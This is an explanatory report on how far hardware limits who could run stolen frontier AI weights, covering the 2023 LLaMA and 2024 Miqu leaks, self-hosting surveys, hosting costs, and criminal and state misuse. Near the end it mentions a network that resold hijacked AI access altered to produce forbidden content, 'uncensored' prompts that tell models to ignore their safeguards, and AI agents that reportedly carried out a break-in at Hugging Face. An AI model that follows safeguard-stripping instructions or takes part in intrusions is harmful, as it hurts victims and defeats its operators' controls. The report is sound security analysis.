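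Epoch AI's comparison ends in August 2025, and Epoch had not added newer models by October 2026. Epoch's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) puts the lag at a year or less and concludes that any new capability will probably be widely available without restrictions in less than a year.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in practical use may be longer. The comparison also relies on exam-style questions and users' ratings of answers, while the most worrying uses of a stolen model may involve agents that work for hours. Once a gaming card has loaded the model, it has little memory left for such long sessions. AISI's shorter lag on cyber tasks is for the best open models, the largest of which need a whole server.

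Even a two-year lag for small machines would be shorter than most of the waits in the table. Someone who has to wait six years before they can afford to run a stolen ten-trillion-parameter model would probably have a free model of similar quality long before then. Keeping the stolen copy would still make sense if open models lacked the ability the thief wanted, for example because their developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. It would also make sense if companies stopped publishing their best weights, since the lag depends on those releases.

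## What earlier leaks and open releases show

Leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024 let outsiders run models that their developers had meant to restrict. The leaks are good evidence of how quickly people find hardware once they have the files. Both models were small by 2026 standards, so the largest open-weight models are a better guide to what would happen with a stolen frontier model.

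### LLaMA in March 2023

In February 2023 Meta invited researchers to apply for access to LLaMA, a family of four language models, and sent approved applicants a download link. On 3 March someone posted the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a download that users share with one another. shawwn (2023), an independent AI researcher, found that the torrent also contained a working link to Meta's own servers. He downloaded the models from that link in about half an hour, compared with more than 16 hours for the torrent. He told everyone about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He put up his own copy in 90 minutes on a storage service with free downloads, and he assumes that thousands of people used that copy.

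Meta's instructions for running the *LLaMA* models split the largest one across eight accelerators. In the table, all the sizes at two bytes per parameter and the last two sizes at four bits per parameter are calculated.

| Model | Accelerators in Meta's instructions | Size at two bytes per parameter | Size at four bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1 | 14 GB | 4 GB |
| 13 billion | 2 | 26 GB | just under 8 GB |
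| 33 billion | 4 | 66 GB | about 19 GB |
| 65 billion | 8 | 130 GB | about 37 GB |

These instructions specified more hardware than the models needed. *Brace for impact* (gHacks, 2023) reported that by 4 March one user had loaded the smallest model into about 22 GB of accelerator memory. The best gaming cards of the time had 24 GB. Two days later shawwn told The Verge that the largest model ran on a single A100, which cost about $2 an hour. He had probably stored it at one byte per parameter, since an A100 has at most 80 GB. Moonshot AI recommends 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, which is also eight times the minimum, since the model fits on eight B300s.

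On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program designed to run LLaMA on a MacBook at four bits per parameter. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) describes running the smallest model on his laptop that night and the 13-billion-parameter model the next morning, eight days after the leak. He had expected this to take a few more years. By 13 March other people had the smallest model working on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The Pi took about 10 seconds per token, or nearly three hours for a 750-word answer. The phone took 26 seconds per token, or over seven hours for the same answer.

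Software caused more trouble at first than hardware did. Many of the first people to try LLaMA thought it was bad, and shawwn blamed the default settings in Meta's example code, which made the model pick words too randomly and did nothing to discourage repetition. He changed the settings and got much better answers. A thief with stolen weights and a rough program could make the same mistake and conclude that the model was worthless, but shawwn found the problem within days and shared it publicly.

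### The Mistral model in January 2024

Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a model with 70 billion parameters on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed the leak. An employee of one of Mistral's early customers had released a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2.

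This time, software to run the model already existed. miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* offers the model in three sizes, 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB, all in llama.cpp's file format. As SitePoint explains, llama.cpp can split such a model between a graphics card and ordinary memory, so a well-equipped home computer could run it slowly. On 30 January one user announced results from tests on his own machine (reproduced in TechBriefly, 2024). He measured a higher score for the 41.4 GB version on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, than for any model except GPT-4. That put the compressed copy ahead of Mistral Medium, the company's paid model. This is only one test, but it suggests that a stolen model can be compressed to about five bits per parameter without ruining its performance.

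The delay between leak and home use fell from about a week to at most two days because volunteers had already written the code for LLaMA and related models.

### Why laptops are a poor guide

Running LLaMA on laptops instead of data-centre accelerators depended on compressing its weights, but the largest models are now released with most of that compression already applied. Meta distributed LLaMA at two bytes per parameter, so storing it at four bits cut its size by about 70%. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek publish most of their weights at four bits. To fit on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, K3 would have to shrink by another factor of about 100, which would leave roughly a twentieth of a bit per parameter. No known compression method comes close to that without ruining the model.

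K3's size is a bigger obstacle than its speed. For each token, a computer has to read all 41.4 GB of the leaked Mistral model but only K3's active parameters, which take up 58 GB. A machine that could hold K3 in ordinary memory would therefore run it at about 70% of the Mistral model's speed. But K3 takes up 38 times as much space, and few people own a computer with more than 1,500 GB of memory.

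People who ran the leaked models also had help that a thief who kept the weights secret would not have. Meta had published code that ran LLaMA and a paper that described it, and thousands of hobbyists started working on the model at once because the files were public.

A larger model leaked in July 2024, when the biggest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, appeared online just before its official release. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* gives its size as almost 820 GB, too large for a server with eight H100s without compression. That size would have made the leak a better test of the hardware barrier, but people had little reason to hurry to run the leaked copy because Meta was about to publish the model anyway.

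### Where people run the largest open models

Anyone can download K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the number of people who run such models themselves should indicate how many could run a stolen model of the same size. There seems to be no direct count, but the evidence suggests that self-hosting is common for small models and rare for very large ones.

The best figures come from installations that people have left open to the internet, mostly by accident. In September 2025 Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet, scanned for Ollama, a popular free program for running models on one's own hardware. It found about 10,600 open installations after removing probable decoys (*Ollama Drama*, 2025). About 87% of the models running on them were under 10 GB. Only 0.35% were over 100 GB, and 0.07% were over 500 GB. If each installation had one model running, about seven had a model in the size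 class of V4 Pro and K3.

Some of the owners had wanted a larger model. When Censys asked the installations for their prompts, about one answer in eight began by introducing the model as DeepSeek-R1. The full R1 takes up well over 200 GB even at four bits per weight, and only 0.23% of the running models were that large. Nearly all the models introduced as R1 must therefore have been the much smaller ones that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers and published under the same name. Someone with enough hardware could make and distribute small imitations of a stolen model in the same way.

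*Silent Brothers*, a report by the security company SentinelOne, describes a longer survey with Censys that found a similar pattern. Over 293 days, the survey recorded 175,108 different machines running Ollama in 130 countries. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the compressed formats used four bits. SentinelOne attributes these choices to the limits of ordinary hardware.

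Both surveys probably undercount large models. Ollama is mainly for personal use, and an organisation that owns a whole server is more likely to run vLLM or SGLang and to block public access. But the gap between 87% and 0.07% is too wide for undercounting to explain fully.

Most users go through a host instead. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of llama.cpp, says that language models reach users mostly through cloud services. Li, He and colleagues (2026) write in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that businesses often use open-weight models this way too, even though they could download them. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens that passed through the marketplace OpenRouter and found substantial use of open-weight models. Their data cover only hosted use, so they don't show what share of people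 run models at home.

Even organisations with a good reason to avoid commercial hosts tend to share one installation. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (2026) reports that Dutch universities run open models themselves partly to keep sensitive research data away from outside companies. Delft University of Technology serves several models from a single machine with three Nvidia L40S accelerators. Together these have 144 GB of memory, less than a tenth of what K3's weights need. Some of the universities' data centres can't cool larger accelerators.

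### One host can serve thousands

A host needs enough hardware for the model, but its users need only an internet connection. In the earlier formula, F was the fixed cost of getting a model to run and c the cost of each further unit of work. If u people share a host and each asks for n units of work, each person's share is

F/u + c × n

When a model is too large for one person to run cheaply, F is most of the cost, and a host spreads F across all its users.

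Sharing a server can greatly reduce what each user pays to run V4 Pro. In SemiAnalysis's test, the model produced about 1,350 tokens a second on H200s, apparently on one server, which rents for $885 a day. Suppose each user wants 20 answers of 1,000 tokens a day, and demand varies so much that the server runs at a fifth of its capacity on average. It could then serve about 1,170 people for 76 cents a day each, compared with $885 for one person renting it alone.

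Hosting makes a stolen model cheap for large numbers of light users. Agents reduce this advantage because each one keeps a server much busier than a person asking questions does. A single server can run perhaps 7 to 40 agents at a time, so a host with hundreds of active agents needs many servers, and each heavy user still pays for a substantial share of one.

Counting how many people own suitable hardware therefore underestimates how many could use a stolen model. A better estimate would consider how many hosts would offer the model and whether anyone could stop them.

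### Hosting stolen weights

Hosts of open-weight models can advertise, sign contracts and accept credit card payments, while a company that hosted stolen weights would risk lawsuits, prosecution and the loss of its servers. Open weights also have political support. CBS News reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

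The size of that risk depends on the owner. After the LLaMA leak, users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. At Mistral, Mensch didn't ask for the files to be taken down and only joked that the uploader "might consider attribution". The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported no sign that the company planned to remove them, and they were still on Hugging Face more than a year later.

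Commercial hosts then offered the leaked model openly. Featherless lists a version that a user had converted to another format by 30 January (*152334H/miqu-1-70b-sf*, 2024). Replicate hosts a retrained version, *miqumaid-v1-70b-gguf* by spuuntries, which has been run 14,100 times. So ordinary companies will host a leaked model if its owner doesn't object. An owner who believed the model could help people make weapons would surely object, and most legitimate hosts would then refuse it.

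Takedowns disrupt the hosting of a model more than the copying of its files. Meta's attempt to close the download link failed because shawwn could copy the files for almost nothing. A host that loses its server has to find and pay for another, then spend several hours loading the model, and its users have no access in the meantime. If the authorities seize a server that the host owns, replacing it costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a host that rents under a false name could be back within a day or so if machines were available.

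Secrecy also limits how many people a host can serve. A host with 1,170 customers has to let strangers find the service, and one of them could be the model's developer. A group of 50 people who know each other would be much harder to find, but each would pay about $18 a day for the same server, which is still cheap for a criminal who expects to make money from it.

Customers would also have doubts about such a service. The host could read and keep everything they typed, and hand it over if arrested. They also couldn't easily tell whether they were getting the stolen model or a cheaper one. Li and colleagues found that even lawful hosts offering the same open model differ in speed, the length of conversation they allow and how they handle errors. At $15 per million tokens, 20 answers a day from K3 would cost about 30 cents, plus a little for the questions. A hidden host would therefore need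 to offer something that lawful models can't or won't do.

An unfriendly government would avoid many of these difficulties. It could host a stolen model for its own agencies and companies, and a foreign developer would have no legal recourse there.

### What criminals have used instead

Criminals who wanted a strong model have usually stolen access to a hosted one. The best-known case is Microsoft's lawsuit against a network it calls Storm-2139. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft accused the network of using customers' exposed login details to break into accounts for its AI services, altering what the services would do, and reselling access along with instructions for making forbidden content. Some buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

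The network worked much like a group hosting stolen weights would. A few people with technical skill provided access, and many others used it. Unlike such a group, the network ran on Microsoft's accelerators, and Microsoft's customers were billed for the use.

The Storm-2139 case doesn't show that criminals steal logins because they can't afford hardware. As far as is publicly known, the group had no stolen weights, so it never had to choose between running its own copy of a model and using someone else's. Logins are also much easier to steal than weights, since people leave them in public code by mistake.

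Criminals can run open-weight models themselves instead of using hosted services, and they pay only for the hardware because the weights are free. SentinelOne found at least 201 machines, about 0.1% of those in its survey, with standard "uncensored" instructions to ignore the model's safeguards. It could see only some of the machines' instructions, and the owners may not be criminals. SentinelOne also notes that AI companies have reported criminals and state-backed groups using the companies' hosted services for spam, phishing and disinformation.

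Some criminals still use hosted models when they could download one. Hardware may be part of the reason, since a hosted model runs on the provider's accelerators. But closed models are often better, and using a website is easier than running a server, so cost may not be what deters criminals from running their own models. Exposed Ollama machines offer another way to avoid the cost, because outsiders can use them while the owners pay for the electricity. However, most of these machines can hold only small models, so they are poorly suited to running stolen frontier weights.

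Companies that already own accelerators are a better test, because a lack of hardware can't explain what they do. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that six AI companies in China had used large-scale distillation to copy abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The companies used the models' answers, not their weights. This makes it more likely that people choose access because it is easier to get than weights, whether or not they have the hardware. Distillation also lets these companies improve models that they can sell under their own names.

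Developers' security may also stop most criminals before they need hardware to run a stolen model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts protection at the leading AI companies at roughly RAND's third security level, which should disrupt criminal groups and insiders but not states. If so, the thieves most likely to succeed are states, which can afford the hardware.

### Thefts in 2025 and 2026

No theft or leak of a frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026 appears to be publicly documented. In the nearest case, in April 2026, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. The group could use the model on Anthropic's machines while its access lasted, but there is no report that it copied the weights.

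A lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing happened. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue for stronger requirements to share information, using the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as their example. Hugging Face noticed the attack and disclosed it, and five days later OpenAI revealed that agents built on its own models had carried it out. A state that copied a model's weights, however, would try to avoid detection, and it could run the model on its own accelerators without offering it to outsiders.
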